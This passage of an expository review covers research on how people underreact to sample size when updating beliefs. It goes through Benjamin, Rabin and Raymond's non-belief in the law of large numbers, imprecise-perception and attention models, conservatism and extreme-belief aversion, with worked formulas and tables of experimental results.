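This sensitivity vanished when the proportions differed by about ten percentage points. In one problem, one wheel had shown blue in 1 of 4 spins and the other in 12 of 33. The students favoured the large-sample wheel because its proportion was higher, although it had only an 8% chance of reaching the target and the small-sample wheel had a 19% chance. In another problem, blue had come up in 3 of 4 spins on one wheel and 21 of 33 on the other. The students again favoured the wheel with the higher proportion, this time the small-sample one, although its chance was 81% and the other wheel's was 91%. They used sample size only when the proportions were tied.

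Because the nine problems in this study were deliberately difficult, Kutzner and colleagues gave 117 other students problems with randomly generated samples and a target of either 50 or 80 blue results. The wheel with the higher proportion was the better choice in about 85% of these problems, so a person who looks only at proportions will usually choose well. In the rest, the students tended to choose the better wheel only when the two proportions were equal. One problem with equal proportions compared 2 blue results in 4 spins with 34 in 68, for a target of 80, and 61% of the students correctly chose the wheel with the smaller sample.

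The students had little reason to think hard about sample size, because a difference of ten percentage points in the chance of winning 25 pence is worth only 2.5 pence. Kutzner and colleagues suggest another explanation that would matter more at work. A manager can easily defend hiring the candidate with the better record, but would struggle to justify hiring someone because nobody knew much about them if that employee did badly.

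### How much people value knowing the sample size

Lin (2024), in *Essays on Information and Beliefs*, describes an experiment with Guan and two other colleagues that compared three ways of reporting draws of balls: the full sequence, the count of each colour, and the proportion alone. Participants liked the proportion as much as the count or the sequence, even though it is less informative because it leaves out the number of draws. A person who saw no use for sample size would also be content to hear only the proportion.

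Their beliefs were also closest to Bayes' rule when they saw only the proportion, but this doesn't mean they knew more. Each format has its own correct answer, and people who never saw the sample size couldn't make the mistake of ignoring it.

The preference may have been sensible for some people, since a count adds little for someone who will treat it as a proportion anyway. Lin and colleagues found that participants came closer to the Bayesian answer when they used the format they preferred, and concluded that people have some insight into which information is useful to them. But Kang, Agranov and colleagues found no sign of such insight.

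### Risk attitudes and confusion about prices

The price people will pay for information can depend on their attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, because they give up money for certain and may still guess wrong. The belief data are the main reply to this objection. If people's beliefs respond too weakly to accurate signals, the prices they offer will too, even if they have no particular attitude to risk. In the published abstract, Ambuehl and Li attribute both biases "mainly" to updating, which leaves room for other causes. In another version, they attribute both entirely to updating and not to unusual risk preferences.

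Risk attitudes explain even less in the other experiments. Çelen and colleagues show that an extra ball is worth nothing in their game to a cautious or a daring Bayesian alike, so risk can't account for an average price of about 50 tokens. In the wheel experiment each choice led either to 25 pence or to nothing, and anyone who prefers 25 pence to nothing should want the higher chance of it. (A dislike of unknown odds is a different matter, and may be why most students chose the better-known wheel when the chances were equal.)

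Confusion about the pricing task is a more serious problem. Çelen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people misunderstood the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method and bid too much. Overbidding by the same amount on everything would not hide a response to informativeness. But people who don't know what to bid may stay near a comfortable number, which would make prices look flat even if their beliefs were correct. The students' bids did contain some information, since they offered less for three other students' first guesses than for three balls (74 tokens versus 94 with 60–40 urns and no feedback), although a guess reveals as much as a ball if the person guessing follows Bayes' rule.

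Another distortion could make people seem more sensitive to sample size than they are. *Signal Space* found that people pay more for a signal that can take more values, even when it carries no more information. A sample of 25 balls can give 26 counts and a sample of 5 only six, so people might pay more for the larger sample for that reason alone. A follow-up study found that participants recognised differences in how much information they were getting, which is evidence against simple confusion as the cause.

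Another way to separate beliefs from prices is to make the updating easy. Guan, with Ryan Oprea and Sevgi Yuksel, designed an experiment that removed errors in Bayesian reasoning, and found that people strongly demanded more informative signals when these could improve their choices. This fits the view that weak demand usually comes from faulty updating. When the information could not improve their choices, however, people avoided the more informative signals, sometimes even though this left them worse off. Guan reports evidence that they did so because more informative signals take more mental effort to process. If large samples also take more effort, people may offer little for them even when they understand what the data are worth.

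## The explanation from doubting the law of large numbers

According to the law of large numbers, the average of a random sample gets as close as you like to the true average if the sample is large enough. People who doubt this have a reason to learn too little from large samples. If they think 60 cards drawn from a deck with two thirds *a*'s could easily be half *b*'s, then to them 60 cards are weak evidence about the deck. *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers* (Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, 2014) formalizes this idea, covering both what people expect from samples and what they conclude from them.

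### A new rate for every sample

In the model, a person knows the rate θ at which a process gives *a*'s, such as 50% heads for a fair coin. But the person imagines that each sample has its own rate β, drawn from a distribution with mean θ, and that all N observations in the sample are produced at that rate. For example, the person might act as if one set of 1,000 flips came from a coin that lands heads 42% of the time and the next set from one that lands heads 57% of the time.

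In Benjamin and colleagues' model, the imagined rate only represents a feeling that a sample, however large, may come out differently from the process behind it. It doesn't mean that the person suspects that the coin is biased. After 60 heads in 100 flips, they still expect 50% heads in the next 100.

Call the variance of the imagined rate V. If the rate were fixed at β, the average of N observations would have a variance of β(1−β)/N. Across all the imagined rates, β(1−β) averages θ(1−θ) − V. Adding the variance of the rate itself gives

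believed variance of the sample average = V + (θ(1−θ) − V)/N

For a single observation, V cancels, which leaves the correct value, θ(1−θ). As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the variance approaches V, whereas the correct variance, θ(1−θ)/N, approaches zero.

For calculations, Benjamin and colleagues give the imagined rate a beta distribution with parameters θψ and (1−θ)ψ. The higher ψ is, the closer the imagined rates stay to θ, and V equals θ(1−θ)/(ψ+1). They estimate from earlier experiments that ψ is between 7 and 15. With ψ = 10, a person expects the percentage of heads to have a standard deviation of 21 points in 10 flips of a fair coin, where the correct figure is 16, and 15 points in 1,000 flips, where the correct figure is 1.6.

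### Applying the model to the card decks

The model assumes that people apply Bayes' rule correctly to these mistaken expectations. To illustrate with the card decks, let the imagined rate of *a*'s follow Beta(4,2) for deck A and Beta(2,4) for deck B, so that ψ is 6 and the rates average 2/3 and 1/3. These parameters do not come from Benjamin and colleagues.

To find the probability of a sequence of cards under each deck, the person averages β^Na × (1−β)^Nb over the imagined rates. For beta distributions this average is a ratio of factorials, and most of the factors cancel when one deck's probability is divided by the other's. With equal priors, the result is

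odds on deck A = (Na+3)(Na+2) / ((Nb+3)(Nb+2))

| Cards seen | Correct standard deviation of the share of *a*'s | Believed standard deviation | Correct probability of deck A | Probability in the model | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 *a* | 47 points | 47 points | 67% | 67% | – |
| 4 *a*'s, 2 *b*'s | 19 | 25 | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| 8 *a*'s, 4 *b*'s | 14 | 22 | 94% | 72% | 70% |
| 40 *a*'s, 20 *b*'s | 6 | 19 | 99.9999% | 78% | 70% |
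| Unlimited, two thirds *a*'s | 0 | 18 | 100% | 80% | – |

The model comes much closer than Bayes' rule to the medians from Kahneman and Tversky's study. This supports the model only weakly, because 6 is a convenient value for ψ and lies just below the estimated range. The ceiling would be 83% with ψ at 7 and 97% with ψ at 15. Even with ψ at 6, the model's probability rises by ten points between 6 and 60 cards, while people's answers rose by two.

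The ceiling of 80% is also the correct answer after 4 *a*'s and 2 *b*'s, because with mirror-image decks, an unlimited sample in the expected proportion persuades the person exactly as much as ψ cards in that proportion should. In effect, the person never gives a sample credit for more than ψ observations.

The model also reproduces the intuition that two *a*'s out of two are better evidence than 51 out of 100. The formula gives 77% for the first and 52% for the second, although both justify 80%. Whether the sample has sixty cards or a hundred, the person responds mostly to the proportion, because under the model a large sample's proportion reveals little beyond the imagined rate.

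### What the bias does to learning, buying and risk

How much a doubter can learn depends on how different the alternatives are. With ψ = 10, unlimited draws from one of two urns split 80–20 lead to 99.98% confidence in the right urn. If the urns are split 60–40, confidence reaches only 69%, or odds of 2.25 to 1. A person who starts with odds stronger than 2.25 to 1 on the wrong urn will therefore still favour it after unlimited draws.

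Priors normally stop mattering once there is enough data, but with this bias they always matter. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that this is why people who start out too optimistic about their own abilities can remain so after a lifetime of experience. One of their examples is a person who keeps buying potato chips, believing they can resist them at home.

They make a similar argument about vivid stories. A friend's account of a breakdown would normally have to count as much as thousands of ordinary reports to outweigh a survey of thousands of drivers. If people treat the survey as only ten or so reports, the story can outweigh it with far less exaggerated weight. Most experiments on vivid stories compared them with statistics, so some that seem to show the power of stories may partly show how little weight people give statistics.

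Doubters should also pay too little for large samples. In the game with a £10 prize for guessing the right deck, an unlimited number of cards is worth £5. The person in the illustration thinks that even then the majority will point to the wrong deck 19% of the time, and so would pay only £3.13. A single card is worth £1.67 to both this person and a Bayesian. Going from one card to an unlimited number is therefore worth £3.33, but this person would pay only £1.46 for it.

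Benjamin and colleagues describe a car buyer who can ask a friend or pay more for a magazine's survey of many owners. At some prices, a Bayesian buys the magazine while a doubter asks the friend. A doubter who also thinks that no result could be conclusive, however lopsided, will pay nothing for the magazine if they start out confident enough in their choice of car, because they don't expect the survey to change it.

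The prediction of low demand is firm only for large samples, which the pricing experiments so far have not tested. It is less clear for medium-sized samples, because a doubter expects to learn less from a given result but overestimates the chance of a result extreme enough to settle the question. Someone with a fairly strong opinion may therefore pay for a sample in the hope of a surprising result that is in fact very unlikely.

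People who exaggerate the chance of extreme results also misjudge risks. Suppose someone applies for ten jobs and has an independent 20% chance of getting each one. The chance of no offers is 11%, but a person with ψ = 10 puts it at 21% and may think a job fair is not worth attending. In a lottery where all three numbers must match, each with a chance of one in ten, the same person puts the chance of winning at about 1 in 220 instead of 1 in 1,000, and is too keen to play. People can therefore look too cautious when the extreme result is bad for them and too daring when it is good. For investments, the bad results are usually the ones that matter, so a portfolio of many independent shares or a long series of favourable bets will look riskier than it is.

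### Combining it with the law of small numbers

People can expect too much variation in large samples and too little in small ones because the two biases affect different terms in the formula for the believed variance. Doubting the law of large numbers adds the floor, V. Belief in the law of small numbers reduces the other term, which covers chance variation around the imagined rate.

Rabin's earlier model of the law of small numbers explains the reduction. In it, people think of coin flips as draws without replacement from a small urn. If the urn holds two balls for heads and two for tails, then after a head the chance of another is only one in three. The urn is refilled after every second draw so that the balls never run out. In an appendix to their paper (2014), Benjamin and colleagues combine the two ideas. An imagined rate is drawn at random for the whole sample, and the small urn then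 matches that rate instead of the true one. Heads and tails balance out too neatly around the imagined rate, but this balancing doesn't correct any error in the rate itself.

(The appendix fills the urn at random, with each ball an *a* with probability β. This undoes the effect, because draws from an urn filled in that way are independent even if nobody puts the balls back. The argument needs an urn whose contents are nearly fixed, as in Rabin's original.)

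Suppose the balancing removes a third of the chance variation and ψ is 10. The person then expects the percentage of heads in three flips to have a standard deviation of 27 points, instead of the correct 29. For 1,000 flips, the person expects 15 points instead of 1.6. In inference, the combined model predicts correct conclusions from one observation, overinference from slightly larger samples, and underinference from large ones. The answers to Griffin and Tversky's problems with three heads in three spins and five heads in five spins fit this pattern, but in the pooled experiments only samples of five fit it.

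Benjamin and colleagues first tried a simpler theory, in which people treat every sample as if it had about seven observations. They gave it up because they came to think that the two errors have different sources. The law of small numbers concerns the order of events, and people apply it to long runs as well as short ones. In the coin-flip experiments of Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, participants put the chance of heads at 44% to 50% for a first flip, but at only 32% to 37% after nine heads in a row. A theory in which people only misjudge sample size doesn't explain this drop.

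### Do people's conclusions follow from their expectations?

If mistaken expectations cause underinference, people's conclusions should match what their own expectations imply. Benjamin found two experiments, both published in 1968, that tested this directly.

In one, the poker-chip study by Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards, 24 students judged the samples and then stated how likely each possible result was for draws of 3, 5 and 8 chips from each urn. Their distributions were nearly correct for 3 chips, too flat for 5, and flatter still for 8. The researchers applied Bayes' rule to these distributions and compared the results with the students' earlier answers. For most samples the two were almost equal, so the students had underinferred by about as much as their own expectations justified.

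The exceptions were very lopsided samples, such as eight red chips out of eight, from which the students drew stronger conclusions than their distributions implied. For these samples, small errors in the estimated percentages greatly change the implied odds. An urn with 60% red chips gives eight reds 1.7% of the time, and one with 40% gives them 0.07% of the time, so the odds should be about 26 to 1. A student who writes 1% instead of 0.07% implies odds of less than 2 to 1. Peterson and his colleagues pointed out that their method made it inconvenient to give answers below 1%.

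Wheeler and Beach (1968), in *Subjective Sampling Distributions and Conservatism*, asked 17 students for their expectations about samples of eight, then had them bet on which urn such samples came from, telling them the right answer after each bet. The students' first 20 bets correlated closely with the expectations they had stated at the start, at 0.90 for the group's medians and typically 0.85 for an individual.

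A high correlation alone doesn't show that the amounts match, since a person who always inferred half of what they should would have a perfect one. The later results are more persuasive. After 200 bets with feedback, the students' stated distributions were no longer too flat, and for one urn they had become too narrow. Their final bets again matched their new expectations, so the bets and expectations had changed together.

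Peterson and his colleagues tried to change expectations more directly by showing their students the correct distributions and then repeating the first task. If wrong expectations were the cause, the students should now have drawn stronger conclusions. In the 2014 appendix, Benjamin and colleagues wrote that the students' answers were similar to the earlier ones, but in his 2018 review Benjamin wrote that the students underinferred less. The study apparently didn't report what the students expected from samples after the lesson, so unchanged answers might only mean that the lesson hadn't changed their expectations.

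The two experiments included 41 students in total and used no sample larger than eight. They are good evidence that people's expectations and conclusions are connected, but they can't show that the connection holds for samples of 60 or 1,000, where the model's predictions are most striking.

Partition dependence may also have made the stated distributions flatter than the students' real expectations. If so, the close match between those distributions and the students' conclusions would be partly luck.

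### Where the model falls short

The coin-flip evidence makes partition dependence a more serious problem for the model. When Benjamin, Moore and Rabin chose categories that removed the distortion, people's expectations about 10 flips were roughly right. The model with ψ = 10 puts a 51% probability on the two end categories (0 to 3 heads and 7 to 10 heads), but the correct probability is 34%. In an earlier summary of the experiments, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin wrote that the bias "may not be as stable as previous studies suggest".

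Adding the law of small numbers helps, but not enough. For the believed variance to be right at 10 flips with ψ = 10, the balancing would have to remove 90% of the chance variation. Even the smallest urn that Rabin's model allows removes only half. A much higher ψ would also correct the believed variance at 10 flips, but it would make people too confident about large samples. If people's expectations about ten flips are about right, those expectations can't explain why they underinfer from a dozen poker chips.

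The model also fails for a single draw. It implies that people should infer exactly the right amount, but on average they infer too little. Mistaken expectations could explain this only if people thought that an urn with 70% red chips gives a red chip something other than 70% of the time. Benjamin finds this implausible, and it is hard to see how anyone who has been told what is in the urn could believe it. Something else must cause the error in single draws, and it probably affects larger samples too.

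People also judge the probabilities of very unlikely results to be too similar. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, one head in ten flips is 40 times as likely as none. The model with ψ = 10 reduces this to about 7 times. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that most people would see hardly any difference, though they know of no direct test. The model also requires the average of the distribution to match the true rate. But when Kahneman and Tversky asked about a process with a rate of 80%, people gave a distribution with an average of about 60%, because so much of it lay in the long tail. Judging very unlikely results to be almost equally likely would explain this.

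Flat tails matter most when the alternatives are far apart, as with the card decks split five sixths to one sixth, because a typical sample from one is then extreme for the other. With ψ still at 6, the model gives 82%, 88% and 93% for samples of 6, 12 and 60 cards, but the median answer was 70% for all three. The parameters that suit the other pair of decks therefore don't fit this one.

The model predicts that people will give too much probability to extreme results, but for 1,000 flips they also gave too much to results very close to 500 heads. Benjamin describes a study by Klos, Weber and Weber in which people thought the total from 50 bets was more likely than the total from 5 to land within a fixed distance of its expected value, when it is less likely. These people seem to expect gains and losses to cancel out, which is closer to the law of small numbers.

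Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the model's predictions of people's beliefs about the order of events are clearly wrong. If a whole sample shares one imagined rate, each head suggests a higher rate. With ψ = 10, the chance of another head after nine in a row would be 74%, but people put it at about a third. No single set of coherent beliefs could fit people's answers about both the order of flips and the total number of heads. Their answers about order imply that nine heads out of ten are at least 20 times as likely as ten out of ten, while their answers about totals imply a factor of about 10.

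Benjamin and colleagues think a more realistic theory would start from how people count the sequences behind each total. Balanced totals are common because many different sequences produce them. Ten flips can give five heads in 252 ways but ten heads in only one, and the gap is far larger for 1,000 flips. People who don't realise this could judge each sequence sensibly and still expect far too many lopsided totals. Nobody seems to have fully worked out this idea, and Benjamin and colleagues expect it to be harder to use than their own model.

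### One sample or many

A person in the model imagines a new rate for each sample, so their conclusions depend on what they count as one sample. In the earlier example of 40 *a*'s and 20 *b*'s, with ψ = 6, someone who treats all 60 cards as one sample reaches 78%. Someone who treats them as ten samples of 4 *a*'s and 2 *b*'s reaches 99.94%, and someone who treats each card as a separate sample gets the correct answer. The model can therefore produce anything from severe underinference to none, unless it is combined with a theory of how people group observations.

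The evidence on whether people merge batches of signals is contradictory. Kraemer and Weber's comparison of whole and divided samples suggests that people keep batches separate. But in one of Grether's experiments, participants seemed to merge them. They first saw four draws of the same colour from one of two urns split 80–20, and their median estimate of the probability that it was the urn with more of that colour was 95%. They then saw two more draws of each colour, which cancel out and should not have changed the estimate. The median fell to 70%, as if people had merged all eight draws and looked at the new proportion. Shu and Wu's results fit neither pattern, because on average people drew stronger conclusions when the ten signals came in larger groups.

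People may also group observations differently before and after they see them. Suppose someone buys cards one at a time, and thinks of each new card as a separate sample before buying it but judges all the cards together afterwards. They expect the next card to be as persuasive as a first card. When it barely changes the overall proportion, they buy another with the same expectation. If the early cards are mixed and each one is cheap, they may never stop, which Benjamin and colleagues call a learning trap.

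They found six early experiments on this kind of purchase that compared people with a Bayesian who cares only about the average payout. People bought too much information in four of them and too little in the other two. One of those two, by Pitz and Barrett, also varied how many draws people had already seen while keeping the strength of the evidence the same. The learning trap implies that people who have seen more draws are more likely to keep buying, but in this experiment they bought fewer further draws.

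## Explanations from imprecise perception, caution and avoidance of extreme answers

People who doubt the law of large numbers should still draw the right inference from a single card, but on average people infer too little even from one card. Several other explanations start from errors that can affect how people judge any kind of evidence. In these explanations, a large sample is one example of strong evidence.

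### Imprecise perception of strength

Augenblick and colleagues propose that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Someone who sees a good poll for a candidate knows that the candidate's chances have improved, but not by how much. A person with no idea of the poll's strength would do best to treat it as average evidence, which means overreacting if it is weak and underreacting if it is strong. People with a rough idea make the same two errors, but smaller ones.

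To turn this into a rule, let S be the strength of the evidence, meaning the size of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. (This section uses natural logarithms, so one unit means odds of about 2.7 to 1.) The person estimates S, knows that the estimate is rough, and combines it with an idea of how strong evidence usually is. This works like the town's survey, which the town combined with its prior idea of commuting times. Augenblick and colleagues assume that the logarithms of both quantities follow normal distributions. If the strengths a person is used to have variance v, and the errors in the estimate have variance e, the weight on the estimate is

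β = v/(v+e)

The logarithm of perceived strength is then β times the logarithm of the estimate plus (1−β) times the logarithm of the usual strength, apart from small constants. Averaging over the errors leaves

average perceived strength = k × S^β

where k depends mainly on the usual strength. Perceived and true strength are equal when S is k^(1/(1−β)). On average people overinfer from anything weaker than this and underinfer from anything stronger. The closer β is to zero, the more alike their responses to weak and strong evidence.

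A single crossover doesn't depend on normal distributions. It requires only that people know the direction of the evidence, that their estimates of its strength are right on average and tend to be higher for stronger evidence, and that they move only part of the way from the usual strength towards their estimate. In a related model by Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, imprecision pulls people back towards their prior, so they underinfer on average.

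### Experiments with one card and with basketball

Augenblick and colleagues tested the rule on 500 people they recruited online in 2021. Participants saw one card drawn from either a green or a purple deck, each equally likely, and gave the probability that it came from each deck. In the main version, one deck had a majority of diamonds and the other had an equally large majority of spades. The majority suit made up between 50.5% and 95.3% of the cards. Because the decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, participants saw figures such as 853 diamonds and 812 spades instead of simple percentages.

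The estimates were 0.88 for k and 0.76 for β, which puts the crossover at 64%.

| Correct answer | Answer from the fitted rule | Weight on the card (1 is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.3 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 61% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.73 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.68 |

The overinference is large as a ratio but small in percentage points. Earlier researchers had little chance to see it because, in their experiments with one draw from mirror-image urns, the majority colour always made up at least 60% of each urn.

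A reluctance to answer 50% is unlikely to explain such small differences, because 96% of participants said exactly 50% when the two decks were identical. Another possible explanation is that people exaggerate any difference between a percentage and one half. Thaler (2021) tested this in *Overinference from Weak Signals, Underinference from Strong Signals*, an early report of the experiment, using problems in which one deck was almost evenly split and the other was clearly lopsided. If people exaggerated small departures from one half, the estimate of β should have depended on whether the first deck had 49.5% or 50.5% diamonds. The estimates were 0.60 and 0.54, a difference that could easily be chance.

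A second experiment, with another 500 people, varied the prior as well as the decks. The crossover was 68% and β was 0.61. In a third experiment, Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 basketball fans the score and the time remaining in an imaginary game, told them whether the team with the ball had scored, and asked for each team's chance of winning. A basket late in the fourth quarter is much stronger evidence than one in the first. Compared with a calculator based on past games, the fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it. β was only 0.41, and the crossover was at evidence that would raise a 50% chance to about 55%.

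The crossover can move because people may regard different strengths as usual in basketball and in card games. But the theory doesn't explain how people form their idea of the usual strength, so it can't predict where the crossover will be in a new setting.

Differences between people support the idea that imprecision is the cause. The pattern was stronger in early rounds and among participants who did badly on a short reasoning test. According to Thaler, people who got all three reasoning questions right gave weak cards 0.52 less weight than people who got none right, and gave strong cards 0.15 more. The pattern was also stronger among people whose weights varied more from card to card, but this is partly automatic, because overreacting to weak cards and underreacting to strong ones makes a person's weights vary.

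### One strong card or many weak ones

If people perceive a sample as a single piece of evidence, the rule implies underreaction to sample size. At a fixed proportion, S grows linearly with the number of cards, so people's log odds grow with that number raised to the power β. If β is 0.76, ten times as many cards multiply the log odds by 5.8 instead of 10. In the pooled urn experiments, a sample ten times as large multiplied people's log odds by only 2.6.

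The card decks from Kahneman and Tversky's study also show the gap. The third column below applies the fitted rule to a single card that carries as much evidence as the whole sample.

| Cards seen | Correct answer | Rule's answer for one equally strong card | Median answer to the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 *a*'s, 2 *b*'s | 80% | 76% | 68% |
| 8 *a*'s, 4 *b*'s | 94% | 87% | 70% |
| 40 *a*'s, 20 *b*'s | 99.9999% | 99.8% | 70% |

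The comparison is rough because it combines two very different groups of participants, and the last row goes far beyond the strengths that Augenblick and colleagues tested. Even so, imprecise perception of single cards could account for a little under half of the shortfall in log odds for 6 and 12 cards, and a little over half for 60. The unexplained part for 60 cards is still the difference between 99.8% and 70%.

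In an experiment reported by Thaler, participants first saw single cards, then three cards at once in five further problems. Sometimes all three cards were the same suit, and sometimes one differed from the other two. Thaler chose the decks so that many of these samples justified the same answer as a single card from a more lopsided deck. People responded less to the three cards than to the equivalent single card. Augenblick and colleagues describe this reduction as "essentially constant for all strengths", and therefore separate from their main effect. For weak evidence, the reduction roughly cancelled the main effect, so people responded about correctly to three weak cards.

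A sample of three matching cards has a proportion of 100%, just as a single card does, so a less impressive proportion can't explain the weaker response. People also didn't apply the rule to each card and add up the results. Each of the three cards is a third as strong as the single card, and people overrate weak cards relative to strong ones, so adding them up would have produced a response about 30% stronger.

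One weakness is that participants always saw the three-card problems after the single cards, so they may have become less responsive by then. But during the single-card rounds, they gave less and less weight to weak cards and slightly more to strong ones. If that trend continued, it could explain a weaker response to three weak cards but not to three strong ones.

Perhaps people perceive the strength of a sample less precisely when it has more cards. This would pull their answers more strongly towards the usual strength, so larger samples should make people less sure when the evidence is strong but more sure when it is very weak. But in Thaler's experiment, people responded less to three cards at every strength. In Griffin and Tversky's coin study, the median answer fell from 63% to 54.5% as the sample grew from 3 spins to 17, even though the evidence was weak and the correct answer was only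 60%. Greater imprecision could explain these results only if people were pulled towards something close to no evidence, as in Enke and Graeber's model.

### Attention to some features of the evidence

Augenblick and colleagues also describe a version of their theory in which a signal's strength has several components and people attend to only some of them. If everyone attends to the same components, two signals of equal strength can produce different responses. This version fits samples well. Someone who notices only the proportion of heads will be more impressed by 3 heads in 3 spins than by 10 in 17 spins, although both are equally strong evidence.

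Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, develop a similar model, in which people start from an estimate of the evidence's strength based on experience and adjust it for each feature of the evidence according to how much they attend to that feature. Neglecting one feature makes people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. When people neglect several features, insensitivity to one may make them too sensitive to another, so they may overreact to strong evidence as well.

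A theory based on attention can account for the pooled urn experiments by assuming that people attend more to the proportion than to the sample size or the make-up of the urns. But unless researchers measure attention separately, this assumption only restates the finding. The theory must also explain why the proportion attracts so much attention.

### Attention to some of the possible causes

Ba, Bohren and Imas (2023), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, model limited attention to the hypotheses instead of the evidence. In their model, people first simplify the problem by focusing on the hypotheses under which the evidence is most probable, and so give these too much weight. They then apply Bayes' rule to the simplified problem, but process it imprecisely, which pulls their answers towards a default.

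One example is an asset that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good asset's price rises 70% of the time and a bad one's rises 30% of the time. After one price rise, the probability that the asset is good should go from 50% to 70%. With only two possibilities there is little to simplify, so imprecision has the larger effect and people's estimates stay below 70%.

If there are also three intermediate types, whose prices rise 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, and all five are equally likely, a price rise should increase the probability of the best type only from 20% to 28%. But the price rise draws people's attention to the best type and away from the other four, so they put its probability above 28%.

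The model predicts overreaction when there are many hypotheses, the evidence is weak, or the prior favours intermediate hypotheses. It predicts underreaction when there are few hypotheses, the evidence is strong, or the prior favours extreme hypotheses. When priors are unequal, it also predicts that people will underreact to expected news and overreact to surprising news. For example, if the asset has an 80% chance of being good, a price rise should increase this to 90%. The model predicts that people will underreact to the rise, and may even answer below 80% because of imprecision, but will overreact to a fall.

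Ba and colleagues tested these predictions on 2,210 people in tasks with 2 to 11 possible bags of coloured balls. People generally underreacted when there were two equally likely bags. With three, a majority overreacted at every signal strength, and the overreaction grew as the number of bags increased. For any given number of bags, people overreacted most to weak evidence. When the priors were unequal, they underreacted to expected draws and overreacted to surprising ones. They also updated in the wrong direction nearly three times as often after an expected draw as after a surprising one.

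The researchers also tracked people's attention, which went overwhelmingly to the bag most likely to produce the ball they had seen. People overreacted more when the task put more strain on their attention.

Imprecision alone captured all the predictable variation in answers for two bags but only 36% for three or more, where the two-stage model captured 92%. A general pull towards equal probabilities also fails with many bags, because in the five-type example it would keep people's answers below 28%.

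People saw only one ball in these experiments, so applying the model to larger samples is an extrapolation. Large samples are strong evidence, which favours underreaction, but estimating an unknown percentage involves many hypotheses, which favours overreaction. The sample size at which people go from too sure to not sure enough should therefore be larger for estimates than for choices between two urns. Most later draws in a long sequence confirm what people already believe, so underreaction to expected draws could make beliefs fall further behind the evidence as the sample grows.

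### Conservatism

Conservatism was the explanation that attracted most attention in the 1960s. Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards proposed in 1966 that people understand how strong each piece of evidence is but give it too little weight when they combine it with the rest. In Grether's equation, this means the weight on the evidence, c, is below 1 and the weight on the prior is correct. But Benjamin points out that Grether's equation only describes people's answers, while conservatism is a theory of how people reach those answers.

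Edwards thought the best evidence for the theory was that c stayed about the same whatever mixture of colours people had drawn. A stable c suggests a real feature of how people think. But c was lower when the urns differed more and, in experiments that showed the draws one at a time, when there were more draws. Supporters of the theory could explain the effect of more draws by saying that more evidence is harder to combine, but they had no clear explanation for why c was lower when the urns differed more.

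In other experiments, people supplied the likelihoods themselves. For example, they estimated how probable reconnaissance reports would be if war was imminent and if it was not. After seeing some reports, they changed their beliefs less than their own estimates implied. Benjamin gives two reasons to doubt the apparent conclusion that they understood the evidence but failed to combine it. People may have been unsure of their estimates or stated them with error, in which case Bayes' rule applied to those figures is the wrong standard. The researchers also assumed that the reports were independent. If two reports each justify odds of 4 to 1, together they justify 16 to 1 if they are independent, but only 4 to 1 if the second repeats the first.

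In the poker-chip experiments described in the previous section, people's conclusions matched what their own stated expectations implied for most samples. If people understood samples but combined evidence badly, their conclusions should have been weaker than that, so the results count against this explanation.

Conservatism predicts that people will underinfer from one card, but it is less clear why combining information should be difficult with a single card and two equally likely decks. If c is always below 1, people should underinfer from both weak and strong cards, but Augenblick and colleagues found that people gave the weakest cards about twice the correct weight.

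### Avoiding extreme answers

People may work out roughly the right probability but avoid believing or stating anything close to 0% or 100%. Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond call this extreme-belief aversion. It would affect a near-certain belief in the same way whether that belief came from a large sample, one accurate signal or a strong prior, so it is not specifically about evidence.

Wesley DuCharme argued in 1970 that avoidance of extreme answers accounted for much of the apparent conservatism. In two experiments, participants judged which of two normal distributions a set of draws came from. Their answers were almost exactly right when the correct log odds were between −1 and +1, and not extreme enough outside that range. On the natural-log scale that Benjamin uses, this range corresponds to probabilities from 27% to 73%. The pattern was the same after one draw as after several. DuCharme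 and Cameron Peterson had found similar results in 1968, when they asked for odds, a scale without an upper limit.

These results are hard to reconcile with conservatism, which predicts a shortfall at every strength. They also offer a simple explanation of why the accuracy ratio falls as samples grow. Larger samples usually justify more extreme answers, which people tone down.

But avoidance of extreme answers can't be the only bias, because people give different answers to problems with the same correct answer, such as 3 heads in 3 spins and 10 in 17. The students who judged those spins were also willing to give answers above 90% after 5 heads in 5. Benjamin cites a similar result from Kraemer and Weber's experiment, where the correct answer was always 60%, so there was no extreme belief to avoid.

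Other comparisons in Griffin and Tversky's experiments hold the correct answer fixed and vary the prior. People's answers were less extreme when the priors were more extreme, so they were neglecting the priors and not just avoiding extreme answers. Benjamin concludes that extreme-belief aversion probably contributes to the errors in these experiments but can't fully explain them. The aversion may be another form of partition dependence, since an equal split between two urns is 50%, and a pull towards 50% keeps people away from both ends of the scale.

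### What each explanation predicts

Most of these explanations predict that people's log odds will fall further short of the correct log odds as a sample grows, so that result alone can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ more when the total evidence stays the same and only its form changes.

One such test increases the number of observations while keeping the surplus of one colour fixed. Another replaces several weak cards with one accurate card. In a third, people choose which of two samples is stronger evidence, such as 8 heads in 10 flips or 70 in 100.

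| Explanation | Larger sample, same total evidence | One accurate card in place of several weak ones | Sample people should choose as stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grasp of how sampling variation shrinks | Weaker conclusion | Stronger conclusion | 8 of 10 |
| Imprecise perception of total strength | No change | No change | 70 of 100 |
| Attention to the likeliest hypotheses, then imprecise processing | No change | No change | 70 of 100 |
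| Conservatism, with a fixed c | No change | No change | 70 of 100 |
| Conservatism that worsens with more observations | Weaker conclusion | Stronger conclusion | 70 of 100, unless c falls very steeply |
| Extreme-belief aversion | No change | No change | 70 of 100 |
| More attention to proportion than to size | Weaker conclusion | Depends on attention to the decks | 8 of 10 |
| What experiments found | Weaker conclusion | Stronger conclusion | 8 of 10 |

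(The entries for Ba and colleagues' model assume that people treat the whole sample as one signal.)

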